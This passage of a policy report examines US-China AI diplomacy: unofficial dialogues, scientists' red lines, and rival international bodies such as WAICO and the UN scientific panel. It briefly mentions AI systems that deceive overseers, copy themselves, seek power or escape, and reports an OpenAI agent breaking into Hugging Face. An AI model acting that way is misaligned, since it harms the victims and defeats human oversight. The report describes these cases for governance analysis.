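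Sullivan defended the statement by saying "you need to start somewhere". He was less worried about an immediate danger than about two nuclear powers with advanced AI being unable to agree on "basically anything" in this area. On this view, the statement sets a norm (a shared standard of acceptable behaviour) that later talks can build on. A norm can also have some effect inside a government, even without inspections. For example, an officer who opposes automating part of the nuclear system can argue that the president has already promised otherwise.

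The case for a norm is stronger for Lima than for Shenzhen because Chinese officials can cite the Lima sentence, which their own ministry published, but not an American television interview.

There is less evidence that such statements lead to technical talks. Reagan and Gorbachev's 1985 declaration that a nuclear war must never be fought came about two years before their governments agreed on risk reduction centres and a missile treaty. Arms negotiators were already at work when the declaration was made, so it did not produce those agreements by itself. The Lima statement had no negotiators to take it further, and two years later the United States and China have announced no talks on AI in nuclear command. The planned memorandum on crisis communication gives them a chance to begin, for instance by requiring each side to say whether a person or a machine was in control during a dangerous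 encounter.

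## What do unofficial dialogues achieve?

While the official talks lapsed, scholars, retired officers and company staff kept meeting. Concordia AI counts 12 unofficial dialogues on AI safety between China and the West, according to Kimmel. Some deal with weapons and others with frontier models or biology, but some people attend several of them. Participants say the dialogues helped prepare the Lima statement on nuclear weapons. The public evidence supports a weaker claim, that they made the idea behind the statement familiar to Chinese specialists before officials agreed on it.

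### Brookings and Tsinghua

One of the earliest dialogues links the Brookings Institution in Washington with Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS). It grew out of a conference in Beijing in July 2019, where Brookings staff approached Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister who chaired CISS. The first round took place that October. Fu led the Chinese side, and John Allen, a retired US general who was then president of Brookings, led the American side, as the South China Morning Post reported.

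Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue, explained the motive in Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations between the United States* (2025), a public discussion among members of both teams. Talk of an AI arms race was spreading, and the founders feared that poor communication would push each country to build up faster than it wanted. They also hoped that norms worked out between the two leading powers would later spread to other countries, as some nuclear norms had.

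The teams had held 14 rounds of talks by June 2026, according to Tsinghua CISS. They meet in third countries and met by video during the pandemic. Australian mining billionaire Andrew Forrest's Minderoo Foundation and the Berggruen Institute fund the talks, and neither government does, according to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*. Colin Kahl, who ran the Pentagon's policy office under Biden until 2023, later headed the American team.

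In the early rounds, each side wrote memos on how AI systems fail. Meserole thinks these were among the most useful exchanges, because they weakened the common argument that there is no point in being careful when the other side does not understand the dangers. Jacquelyn Schneider, a war-gaming specialist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, wrote scenarios about accidents with AI-enabled weapons without saying which country owned the weapon. In some later games, Americans and Chinese played on the same team. The two sides took turns writing scenarios, and their choices showed what each feared most.

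The best-known product of the unofficial dialogues is a pair of glossaries. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) contains the American definitions, and Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024) contains the Chinese ones. Each team wrote its own definitions rather than trying to agree on a single text. At a round in Munich in February 2025, the teams put forward 20 terms related to AI risk, and each side then defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). The American list now defines "loss of control" as a situation in which people cannot direct or oversee an AI system, for instance because it deceives them or copies itself.

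Parallel definitions show where the two sides mean different things by the same phrase. Dong Ting, a CISS researcher who worked on the glossary, said that when the teams discussed "meaningful human control", they wanted to find out why they understood it differently, not only to agree on a wording. China Focus calls the result a modest contribution that can survive political disruption. Governments have also been slow at this kind of work. Xiao Qian, the CISS deputy director, pointed out that the five recognised nuclear powers took ten years to produce a glossary of nuclear terms.

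### Retired officers and accident investigations

Another military dialogue met in Thailand in May 2024, around the time of the official talks in Geneva. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) does not name the convener. One of the Americans was Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first head of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center.

This group had worked on definitions and a voluntary code of conduct for autonomous weapons before it turned to testing. In one exercise, a faulty algorithm caused one imaginary country's weapon to kill another country's pilot. Participants quickly saw that nobody would believe it was an accident unless the weapon's owner could show that it had tested the weapon carefully beforehand. They then drafted standards for what a country should do after such an accident, including finding the cause and keeping the weapon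 out of use until engineers had fixed it.

The meetings were not always friendly. An American participant recalled a Chinese official suggesting that a 75 percent safety level was enough and asking whether that would mean "one dead American". The official may have been joking.

### What the scientists asked for

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together senior computer scientists rather than security specialists. Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua, Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, started the series in October 2023, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). The Safe AI Forum, a non-profit, organises the meetings, and each one ends with a public statement.

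| Meeting | Main concern | What the signatories asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | Extreme risks from advanced AI | Global action on safety research and regulation |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Abilities that no AI system should have | Red lines against systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek power, deceive their makers, help to build weapons of mass destruction or carry out serious cyberattacks on their own |
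| Venice, September 2024 | Preparing for an AI emergency | An international body for emergency preparedness, proof from developers that their systems will not cross the red lines, and independent research on verification |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Misalignment, in which a system pursues aims its makers did not intend | Safety assurances from developers, red lines that others can verify, and more research on safe design |
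| London, April 2026 | Cyberattacks and biological misuse by non-state groups | Testing before release, delays where the results are worrying, and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA |

The Venice statement, as given in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, suggested that countries could enforce standards by making compliance a condition of access to their markets. It also called for incident reporting, two years before Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for it.

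The London statement is more urgent and practical than the earlier ones. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026), a Chinese news page, reprints it in English. The signatories expected non-state groups with very few resources to gain some state-level cyberattack abilities within a year. They said the United States and China had a particular responsibility to coordinate, and asked for a "legal compact" on testing rather than voluntary promises alone. They also suggested removing dangerous biological knowledge from the training data of open-weight models. Chinese scientists therefore supported limits that would heavily affect Chinese companies, although they could not commit those companies to them.

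IDAIS has had some access to the Chinese government. On the second day of the Beijing meeting, the scientists presented their red lines to senior officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). Their enthusiasm did not commit them to anything, and neither government appears to have adopted the red lines.

### Biology, trade and other conveners

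Some of the most specific requests concern biology. In February 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit organisation, and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association published the *Joint Statement on Shared Priorities for Strengthened Biosecurity and Responsible AI-Biotechnology Innovation*. It supports compulsory screening of DNA orders and of the customers who place them. It also says that nobody should ever create "mirror life", organisms built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules. Unlike the two glossaries, it is a single text signed by both a Chinese and an American organisation.

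Other dialogues cover AI as part of the economic relationship. The National Committee on US-China Relations and the China-US Green Fund held their eighth meeting on the digital economy in Beijing on 28–31 October 2025, during which Trump and Xi met in Busan. Former officials, scholars and business people discussed and made recommendations on chips, AI, mobile networks and better communication between the two governments (the National Committee's *Consensus Agreement* (2025)). In August 2026 the Asia Society took part in a track 1.5 meeting in Beijing with Chinese government agencies, where AI was on the agenda (MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026)). This was less than a month before Bessent and He Lifeng met in New York, but no public account connects the two meetings.

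Carnegie's Scott Singer also convenes dialogues between American and Chinese AI experts. Concordia AI tests models for dangerous abilities, publishes English accounts of Chinese policy and runs a forum at the annual World AI Conference in Shanghai. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* lists Bengio, the American scholar Alondra Nelson and Tsinghua's Xue Lan among the forum's speakers in July 2026. English publications like these may be more useful than another dialogue to Americans who cannot read Chinese policy documents or join a closed meeting.

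### Science that includes both countries

Researchers from the two countries also meet in international projects, where neither has to negotiate with the other. In April 2025 more than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore to agree on research priorities for AI safety. They included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and academics from Tsinghua and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The resulting Singapore Consensus covers how to assess risks, build trustworthy systems and keep control of them in use. It sets out research problems and does not oblige any government to fund them.

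The International AI Safety Report grew out of the Bletchley summit. Bengio chairs this regular review of the scientific evidence. More than 30 countries backed the second edition, published on 3 February 2026 (Fattahi 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI has been on the writing team (Carnegie Council, *The State of AI Safety in China*).

Some evidence suggests that Chinese policy specialists use the report. On the day Trump arrived in Beijing in May 2026, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a leading state think tank, published an essay that cited the report on the pace of AI progress. The essay warned that losing control of AI could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. A Chinese institute can probably cite an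 international report on such risks more comfortably than it can cite an American government paper.

### Do the companies talk to each other?

Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere met Chinese AI experts in Geneva in July and October 2023. The Financial Times revealed the meetings in January 2024, and the governments knew about them, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence, secret summit between US and Chinese companies*. That headline is misleading because the Chinese participants came from Tsinghua and state-backed institutions, and ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu did not attend, according to Asia Business Daily's *Advanced Technology Hegemony War US-China AI Safety 'Secret Meeting'*. The Shaikh Group, which usually mediates conflicts in places such as the Middle East, convened the meetings.

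Chinese and American companies have worked together more directly on technical standards. In September 2024, Ant Group, Tencent and Baidu joined Microsoft, Google and Meta in a project on security standards for language models, according to GZERO Media's *American and Chinese companies set new standards*. OpenAI and Anthropic were not among the companies the article named. Such standards help businesses buy and connect software safely, but they do not specify whom a developer should contact when an AI agent escapes.

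The leading American developers Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded a safety body, the Frontier Model Forum, in 2023. It started without a Chinese member, although its executive director, Meserole, co-founded the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue. Oxford Martin AIGI's *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* recommends that such bodies either admit Chinese companies or set up separate talks with them.

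Companies from both countries have also made the same promises without dealing with one another. At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, the Chinese developer Zhipu, now Z.ai, joined American companies in promising to publish plans for managing severe risks. By mid-2025 no Chinese signatory had kept those commitments, and signatories elsewhere had complied unevenly, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*. Chinese executives have since become more willing to speak in public. Tsinghua CISS notes that Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek and Tang Jie of Z.ai have both discussed artificial general intelligence and the need for safety testing. But there is little public sign of regular contact between the leading developers' safety teams, who would know most about an incident in its first hours.

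### From a seminar to an official text

The Thailand group's idea about accident investigations shows the steps a proposal would have to go through. First, participants test it in a scenario and find that general principles do not help. They then write it down, which often exposes a misunderstanding. Shanahan said the two sides had talked past each other on autonomous weapons until both "put things down in print".

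Someone then has to tell a government what was discussed. American participants often do this informally. A former official who took part told DefenseScoop that former officials can "basically debrief over a beer" with old colleagues. The Thailand team also met Pentagon officials before the trip and planned to see them again afterwards. Chinese participants probably report in writing to their institutions or to a ministry.

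A serving official then has to adopt the idea and persuade other agencies. Many proposals probably fail at this stage, given the "expertise-authority gap" that Asia Society sees in both capitals. An accident standard might interest the Pentagon's testing experts but never reach anyone preparing a summit.

If a proposal from an unofficial dialogue reaches official talks, diplomats negotiate the wording and usually shorten it. A page on how to investigate a weapon failure might become a sentence about developing military AI responsibly. The leaders then approve the sentence, and each government publishes it as its own. By then its origin is hard to trace. In Brookings' podcast *From Geneva* (2026), R. David Edelman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who takes part in the Brookings dialogue, describes this as an advantage because governments keep "total deniability".

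### Who put the nuclear sentence into the Lima statement?

Kahl said in January 2025 that both teams in the Brookings dialogue had agreed to keep humans in control of nuclear launch decisions, and that Biden and Xi had then "endorsed this principle" in Lima. Forrest, the funder, went further and said the leaders' agreement came from the glossary.

The dialogue began five years before Lima, but the American government already had the idea by 2022, when it made its own promise alongside Britain and France. In June 2023, Sullivan publicly suggested that the nuclear powers keep a human "in the loop" (Deccan Herald's *US will try to bring China into arms control talks*). Shortly before the Woodside meeting that November, the China specialist Bonnie Glaser said that the White House wanted to talk to Beijing about limits on AI in nuclear command (Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI ‘risk and safety’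 talks with China* (2023)).

The wording of the Lima sentence also suggests that it came from official sources. It resembles a shortened version of the 2022 promise, which covered all actions critical to nuclear decisions. The American glossary defines meaningful human control over weapons in general and has no entry on nuclear decisions. The direction of influence is harder to judge because Kahl was in charge of Pentagon policy when the Biden administration made its nuclear promise, so he could have brought the idea from the government into the dialogue.

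Unofficial talks are more likely to have mattered on the Chinese side. Sullivan (2026) writes in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* that the statement took more than a year to negotiate. Agreeing to it would separate Beijing from Russia, which had opposed similar language elsewhere. By then Chinese specialists had worked through scenarios about AI and nuclear weapons with Americans, and some of them may have told officials that the statement was safe to accept. Fu Ying had the contacts to do so. But nobody has publicly named anyone who took the idea to the Chinese government, and no memo has appeared. Sullivan calls unofficial talks valuable but does not credit them with the agreement.

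An anonymous participant in the Thailand dialogue made a similar claim about Woodside, telling DefenseScoop that AI would probably not have been on the leaders' list in 2023 without unofficial talks, because officials first needed to become comfortable with such a complicated subject. That is plausible, and China-US Focus also says these dialogues laid a foundation for the official one. But AI could also have reached the leaders' list in other ways. Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, discussed AI with Chinese leaders in July 2023 while visiting as a private citizen, according to Newser's *Kissinger Gets a Warm Welcome From Xi Jinping*. Biden said after Woodside that almost every major leader he met wanted to talk about AI.

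The London scientists warned about non-state groups in April 2026, a month before Bessent spoke of a protocol on them. That order doesn't show that the scientists influenced him, because Anthropic's Mythos Preview could have led the scientists and the Treasury to the same concern separately.

### Who is in the room?

Most of the Chinese participants work for state universities or institutes, and their careers can suffer if they contradict official policy in front of foreigners. But officials also listen to them because of these ties. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes Fu, Yao and Xue as policy entrepreneurs, people who promote new ideas from positions close to the government. Meeting a fully independent scholar whom no official reads would do little to help an American get a message to Beijing.

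The dependence limits discussion of some subjects more than others. Schneider said the Americans could discuss policies their government had published on military AI, but were still waiting for comparable Chinese documents. The Chinese experts disagreed quite openly about artificial general intelligence. Lu Chuanying, a cybersecurity scholar on the Chinese team, doubted that current methods would lead to it, and Xiao described a "fierce debate" about it within China.

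The American participants, by contrast, now have fewer former colleagues in government to brief. Kahl served under Biden, and Edelman and his Brookings colleague Ryan Hass worked in Barack Obama's White House. In May 2026 Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies said there was "almost no support" among American policymakers for formal talks with China on AI governance. But the administration was listening to the industry, and two industry sources told The Times that insiders were advising it to seek narrow deals on specific risks. Company executives may therefore be better placed than think tanks to bring ideas to the current White House, but they have had little recorded contact with their Chinese counterparts.

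Travel is another obstacle. In 2023, China widened its counter-espionage law to cover documents and data related to national security, but did not define these closely. A 2020 American proclamation barred entry to many Chinese graduate students and researchers with links to institutions that support China's military. Meeting in Munich or Thailand avoids some of these problems but costs more, and junior engineers may find it harder to attend than well-known professors.

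This helps explain why the same names recur. *International Dialogues on AI Safety* lists Yao as a signatory in Oxford, Beijing and Venice, and he signed again in London. Zhang helped found IDAIS and also worked on the Singapore Consensus, as did Xue. Tsinghua supplied Chinese participants for the Brookings dialogue, IDAIS and the Geneva company meetings. The twelve dialogues may therefore not all give Americans separate views of Chinese thinking, and an official who distrusts people linked to Tsinghua could dismiss several dialogues at once.

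Kimmel found signs that these regulars view official talks differently from people who have negotiated for the American government. Seven former officials and six people involved in unofficial work or AI safety rated 12 possible topics for official talks. The former officials thought progress was more likely than not on only two: nuclear risk, and the use of new models to repair flaws in open-source software. The other group was more hopeful about nearly every topic. The poll covered only 13 people, most of them Kimmel's own contacts, so it cannot show which group is right, but it suggests that some proposals from unofficial meetings will look naive to the officials who receive them.

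### Closed doors

Privacy makes these meetings possible but hard to judge. Meserole said that the Brookings and Tsinghua teams published nothing about their dialogue for the first few years, which reduced the pressure, and that private dinners helped people trust one another. Shanahan and his colleague asked DefenseScoop to hold its article until the Thailand meeting was over.

Almost all claims that unofficial dialogues succeed come from participants or their funders. Outsiders can count the rounds of talks and read the statements, but they cannot see which proposals officials rejected or whether a debriefing changed anyone's mind. Failed ideas leave no public trace, so the published record probably makes the dialogues look more effective than they are. Conveners could reduce this problem without naming anyone, for example by publishing a list of past proposals and their outcomes.

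### How the conveners reply

The conveners accept much of this criticism. Edelman says the Brookings dialogue rests on mutual interest, not mutual trust, and that an unofficial meeting can never claim more access than an official one. Unofficial meetings are useful because they allow more time for hard problems, while serving officials cannot spend a hundred hours on a dialogue or write a 50-page study of each issue. Shanahan says he goes into every meeting "with my eyes wide open". His anonymous colleague assumes that somebody in the room is always collecting information on the Americans, but does not mind, because a report to Chinese intelligence delivers the Americans' message faster.

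Xiao defends unofficial dialogues as a way for academics to prepare while governments are not ready to talk. The record supports this reasonably well. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams have continued under three American administrations, while the official dialogue of 2024 met once. But preparation helps only if officials use it. Hass calls the mismatched official meeting in Geneva "shambolic". By then the two teams had been meeting for more than four years, and Hass had noticed that the Chinese experts were more sceptical than the Americans about artificial general intelligence. Either this did not reach the American delegation or it made no difference.

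Sullivan concludes that nothing can replace direct talks between governments. Unofficial teams could still make the next official session easier. Most obviously, they could write down what each side means by an "AI incident", as they did with nine other terms in Munich, though neither government appears to have asked for this definition.

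## Why do the two countries back separate international bodies for AI?

China wants rules on AI to come from bodies that any government can join, above all the United Nations, and in July 2026 it launched a new one to spread AI to developing countries. The Trump administration rejects global governance of AI and encourages other countries to buy American systems. The split is fairly recent; in 2024 each government co-sponsored the other's UN resolution on AI.

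On 21 March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a US draft resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, which also urged countries not to use systems that cannot comply with human rights law. China was one of more than 120 co-sponsors. On 1 July, seven weeks after the Geneva talks, the Assembly adopted a Chinese draft on helping developing countries build up their own AI, and the United States co-sponsored it.

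Supporting each other's texts committed the two governments to little, since neither text is binding or covers military AI. But their priorities already differed. The Chinese text also included a call for a fair and non-discriminatory business environment, wording that Beijing could later cite against export controls.

| Text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| UN resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, March 2024 | Wrote it | Co-sponsored |
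| Ministers' statement, Seoul AI summit, May 2024 | Signed | Did not sign |
| UN resolution on building AI capacity, July 2024 | Co-sponsored | Wrote it |
| Paris AI summit statement, February 2025 | Did not sign | Signed |
| UN resolution creating a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue, August 2025 | Accepted without a vote | Accepted without a vote |
| UN vote on the panel's members, February 2026 | Against | For |
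| New Delhi AI summit declaration, February 2026 | Signed | Signed |
| Agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organization, July 2026 | Did not sign | Proposed and signed it |

### From Seoul to New Delhi

At the summits that followed Bletchley, each country signed a statement that the other declined. In Seoul, a week after the Geneva talks, China took part in the ministers' session but did not join the 27 countries and the European Union that signed its statement. In Paris nine months later, China was among about 60 signatories of a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, which the new American administration refused to sign. Vice President Vance also warned other governments there against AI partnerships with authoritarian regimes. There were reasons to refuse besides rivalry with China. Britain did not sign either, complaining that the statement had too little on global governance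 and national security.

In February 2026, both countries signed a declaration in New Delhi that called for secure and trustworthy AI. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, told the summit that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. The United States could evidently sign without contradicting that position because everything the declaration offered was voluntary.

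### The American export programme

*America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published on 23 July 2025, treats AI as a race that the United States has to win. One of its three parts covers diplomacy. According to the plan, many international bodies, including the UN, have proposed burdensome rules or let Chinese companies influence their standards. It recommends countering Chinese influence in these bodies and selling allies the whole American "stack" of chips, data centres, models, security tools and applications.

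An executive order issued the same day created a programme to do this. Groups of American companies propose a package for a country or region, and the Commerce Department chooses which ones to support. Those selected can get help from American diplomats and federal lenders. For instance, a health ministry in Africa might buy a medical chatbot that runs on an American model in a data centre with Nvidia chips. Replacing any one part with a Chinese product would be difficult, which is a large part of the programme's appeal to Washington.

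The programme is designed to attract customers rather than members, so it has no council in which buyers can vote. The administration has come closest to creating an international body with Pax Silica, a group of partner countries it brought together in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips and the minerals used to make them.

American critics of Chinese diplomacy also make a commercial argument. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, warn that the spread of Beijing's regulatory standards would make it easier for Chinese companies to export models and raise costs for American ones. If they are right, an agreement on common standards would also determine which country's companies can sell more easily in third countries, which gives both governments a reason to resist compromise.

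### China's plan and its new organisation

Premier Li Qiang responded to the American plan three days after it appeared. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, he proposed a global organisation for cooperation on AI (CGTN, 2025). China's Global AI Governance Action Plan, published the same day, supports the UN's work on AI and calls for shared computing infrastructure, open-source development and help for poorer countries. Its safety section proposes risk testing, information sharing on threats and arrangements for emergencies.

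China had published similar proposals in 2023 and 2024, but founding the World AI Cooperation Organisation was a bigger step. Basu (2026), in *China's Pivot on Global AI*, describes a shift in Chinese diplomacy from building infrastructure and setting its technical standards to reshaping the norms and institutions of AI governance. Chinese accounts sharply contrast China's approach with Washington's. PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai*, for example, describes the Chinese approach as open and focused on development, and the American one as centred on export controls.

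Twenty-nine countries, including China, signed the agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, a year after Li's speech, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). Reports give its membership as 28, 29 or 38, mostly because they date from different times. Asia Times's figure of 28 partners apparently leaves out China. *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (Fudan University, 2026) records that eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July, including Vietnam, Iran and Georgia. By 9 November, the Chinese foreign ministry counted 38 founding members, according to the Chinese-language news report *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (曹 and 孙, 2026).

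The first 29 countries in the World AI Cooperation Organization included 10 from Africa and 12 from Asia, as well as Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*. No major Western democracy was among them. Any state may apply, and the agreement sets no conditions on how an applicant governs AI at home.

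### What WAICO can do

Magliveras, a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, examined the agreement article by article (2026). The agreement gives WAICO a Secretariat and a Council on which every member sits. The Council needs two-thirds of its members present for a quorum and tries to decide by consensus. If that fails, two-thirds of those voting can pass a decision. With 38 members, a quorum would be 26, and if only 26 attended and nobody abstained, 18 votes would be enough.

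The agreement takes effect after only three ratifications. Magliveras points out that a body with three members could start work quickly but would hardly be worth calling an international organisation, because two governments could make its decisions. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026), and the foreign ministry said three days later that China was the first country to do so. Xinhua had announced the organisation's creation in July.

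WAICO's tasks are to match countries that need AI with countries that can supply it, help train people, bring national strategies and technical standards closer together, support open-source software, and promote "convergence" with the UN's work. It covers only civilian AI, and none of its tasks includes inspecting companies or giving orders to governments. Magliveras thinks WAICO could one day issue binding principles without a new treaty, but members with very different interests would have to agree on them, or a large majority would have to outvote the rest.

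Neither the agreement nor the Chinese announcements give a budget. Members will pay on a scale based on their contribution classes in the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for international mail. The Council can also consider what each member can afford. Foreign governments, companies and individuals may also contribute if the Council approves and the money does not distort WAICO's purposes. Chinese AI companies could therefore help fund an organisation that finds customers for AI.

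### Access first, safety second

Addressing AI risks is one of WAICO's four stated purposes, but the projects announced so far mainly aim to widen access to AI. Xi promised 5,000 training places for people from developing countries over five years, and cooperation centres with Southeast Asia and the African Union. He also offered an AI-powered weather warning system, which may well save lives but does not address the risks of AI itself.

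The Shanghai conference did produce some material on safety. Its outcome documents included an action plan on AI ethics, according to the Shanghai government's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026). The chair's statement called for more cooperation against the abuse of AI by terrorists, extremists and international criminal groups, as Tsinghua CISS notes. This resembles the protocol on non-state groups that Bessent suggested in May. But these were conference documents, and WAICO has announced no programme to test models or report incidents.

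Veronika Blablová, a researcher at the Slovak think tank CEIAS, argues that WAICO treats safety largely as a matter of giving AI to countries that lack it. In CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), she says it mostly brings together projects China was already running with individual countries. There is a case for treating access as part of safety, since a government with no trained staff cannot test a chatbot before putting it in hospitals, or detect that an AI agent has got into its tax records. But spreading powerful models faster than the skills to check them could make such a country less safe. Blablová cites studies in which users could get past the safeguards of some leading Chinese models by prompting more easily than those of comparable Western ones. She thinks WAICO could do some good if it encouraged more rigorous testing.

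The word "safety" also has a different meaning for many Chinese officials. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, by Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, describes visits to the Shanghai conference by several specialists from Asia Society's China centre. People close to Chinese regulators told Alvin Wang Graylin that safety mainly meant security and control of information, including keeping politically sensitive material out of AI answers. Some foreign governments would not want to adopt that standard. But several people raised, without his asking, the idea of an international standard for safety evaluations modelled on the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites. WAICO has not adopted the idea.

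Access may be less dependable than Xi has suggested in his speeches, because much of it relies on open Chinese models. Graylin and colleagues note reports from July that Beijing was considering restricting exports of its most advanced models. American supply has also been unsteady. Blablová mentions that Washington briefly required export licences for foreign access to Anthropic's models, and thinks such changes make China look like the more predictable partner.

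### Why China is outside the institute network

American testers already compare methods with their counterparts abroad through a network of government AI safety institutes and similar offices. The United States announced the network at the time of the Seoul summit and hosted its first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024. The other founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea. In joint exercises, several institutes run the same tests on the same models, often in different languages, and look at why their results differ. On the scale of coordination described earlier, the network's members have reached shared tests, a level the United States and China have not reached with each other.

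According to Lawfare, governments may resist handing decisions on AI to a central body, so some chose a loose network in which institutes can share information without needing everyone's consent. In December 2025 the members replaced "safety" in the network's name with "measurement" and "evaluation", which suited the Trump administration's vocabulary.

There is little public sign that China applied to join the network or that the members invited it. One obstacle was that China had no institute to send. The China AI Safety and Development Association debuted at the Paris summit in February 2025, three months after the network's first meeting, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes the association's main role as representing China abroad. The association does no testing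 of its own, so its member institutes would have to supply the testers.

Politics was probably the larger obstacle, because Kenya joined the network without a big testing institute. Most of the other members are American allies. The American plan of July 2025 also directs CAISI to examine Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points, and that autumn CAISI published a critical evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek. CAISI's staff would find it awkward to judge Chinese models in public while sharing their methods with Chinese institutes, some of which work closely with the models' developers. Chinese testers might also hesitate to show CAISI where Chinese models are weak.

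### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

In September 2024 the UN's members agreed to set up a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue on governing it. The General Assembly created both by resolution on 26 August 2025 (United Nations, *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*). The resolution passed without a vote, so Washington did not try to block it. The panel's 40 members assess evidence but cannot make rules. They serve as individuals for three years and must disclose conflicts of interest (Global Solutions Initiative, *The UN Reaches AI Consensus*).

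American opposition hardened in September 2025, when Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to take central control of AI. When the Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, the United States asked for a vote and called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. It lost by 117 to 2, with only Paraguay joining it. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, while China, Russia and America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, according to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026).

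The United States opposed the AI panel, a group of scientists who write reports that bind nobody. Its worry is easier to understand given the UN's climate panel, whose reports are also non-binding but have shaped climate treaties. China has less reason to worry, since the AI panel cannot inspect Chinese laboratories, and voting for it puts Beijing on the side of most developing countries. Uruguay, speaking for the bloc known as the Group of 77 and China, regretted that anyone had called a vote, the United Nations reported. Scientists from both countries still sit on the panel, which remains one of the few official settings where they can work on the same text.

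The Global Dialogue on AI Governance held its first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, ten days before WAICO's signing ceremony. At the session, UN Secretary-General António Guterres promoted a fund that would pay for skills, data and affordable computing power in poorer countries. Participants had sent more than 1,500 submissions beforehand. Graylin and colleagues report that most non-government groups ranked safety first, while governments ranked building their own capacity first. China's offer of training and cheap models therefore matches what many governments say they want, whatever its motives.

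Guterres does not treat WAICO as a rival. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that he attended the signing and called the organisation a "natural development" of an initiative Xi proposed in 2023. He added that a handful of countries or companies could not govern AI. Michael Caster of the free-speech organisation ARTICLE 19 is more suspicious. He told CEIAS that Beijing builds parallel institutions under its own leadership and, within the UN, prefers processes that give governments the most say and outside groups the least.

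### Safety or denial of technology?

The Security Council took up the argument on 23 September 2026, the day after Trump denounced any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Amodei and Altman asked governments to write rules that their own companies would have to follow. Altman also said that OpenAI had slowed its development before and would do so again, which weakens the common claim that a company in a race cannot slow down. Yoshua Bengio, whom Roytburg describes as a co-chair of the UN panel, wanted AI that "demonstrably remains under our control". Xi used similar words beside Trump the next day.

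Pakistan's foreign minister agreed that people must keep control of AI, but warned that measures taken in the name of safety "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Roytburg reads this as criticism of American chip controls or of rules that would favour a few leading models over open ones. Pakistan is a founding member of WAICO and has close ties to China, so the remark was also useful to Beijing.

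The objection is stronger against some rules than others. OpenAI could manage a requirement for months of expensive testing, but the same requirement might put a small developer in Lahore out of business. A ban on releasing the most capable open-weight models would affect countries that cannot afford to pay an American company for every query. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the Council that during the OpenAI agent's break-in, the safeguards on closed American models had blocked his team from using them for its defence, so it turned to an open Chinese model. The difficulty he described was real, although Hugging Face hosts open models and would lose from restrictions on them.

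Other safety measures don't deny any country technology. If a developer had to warn a government that its AI agent had broken into a hospital's computer systems, a country such as Pakistan would lose no technology and might gain some protection. The same is true of Amodei's suggested ban on using AI to make biological weapons, although enforcing it might require keeping certain knowledge out of open models. A proposal that combined incident reporting with help for poorer countries to investigate incidents would be harder to attack as a way of holding those countries back.

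### Do rival bodies get in the way?

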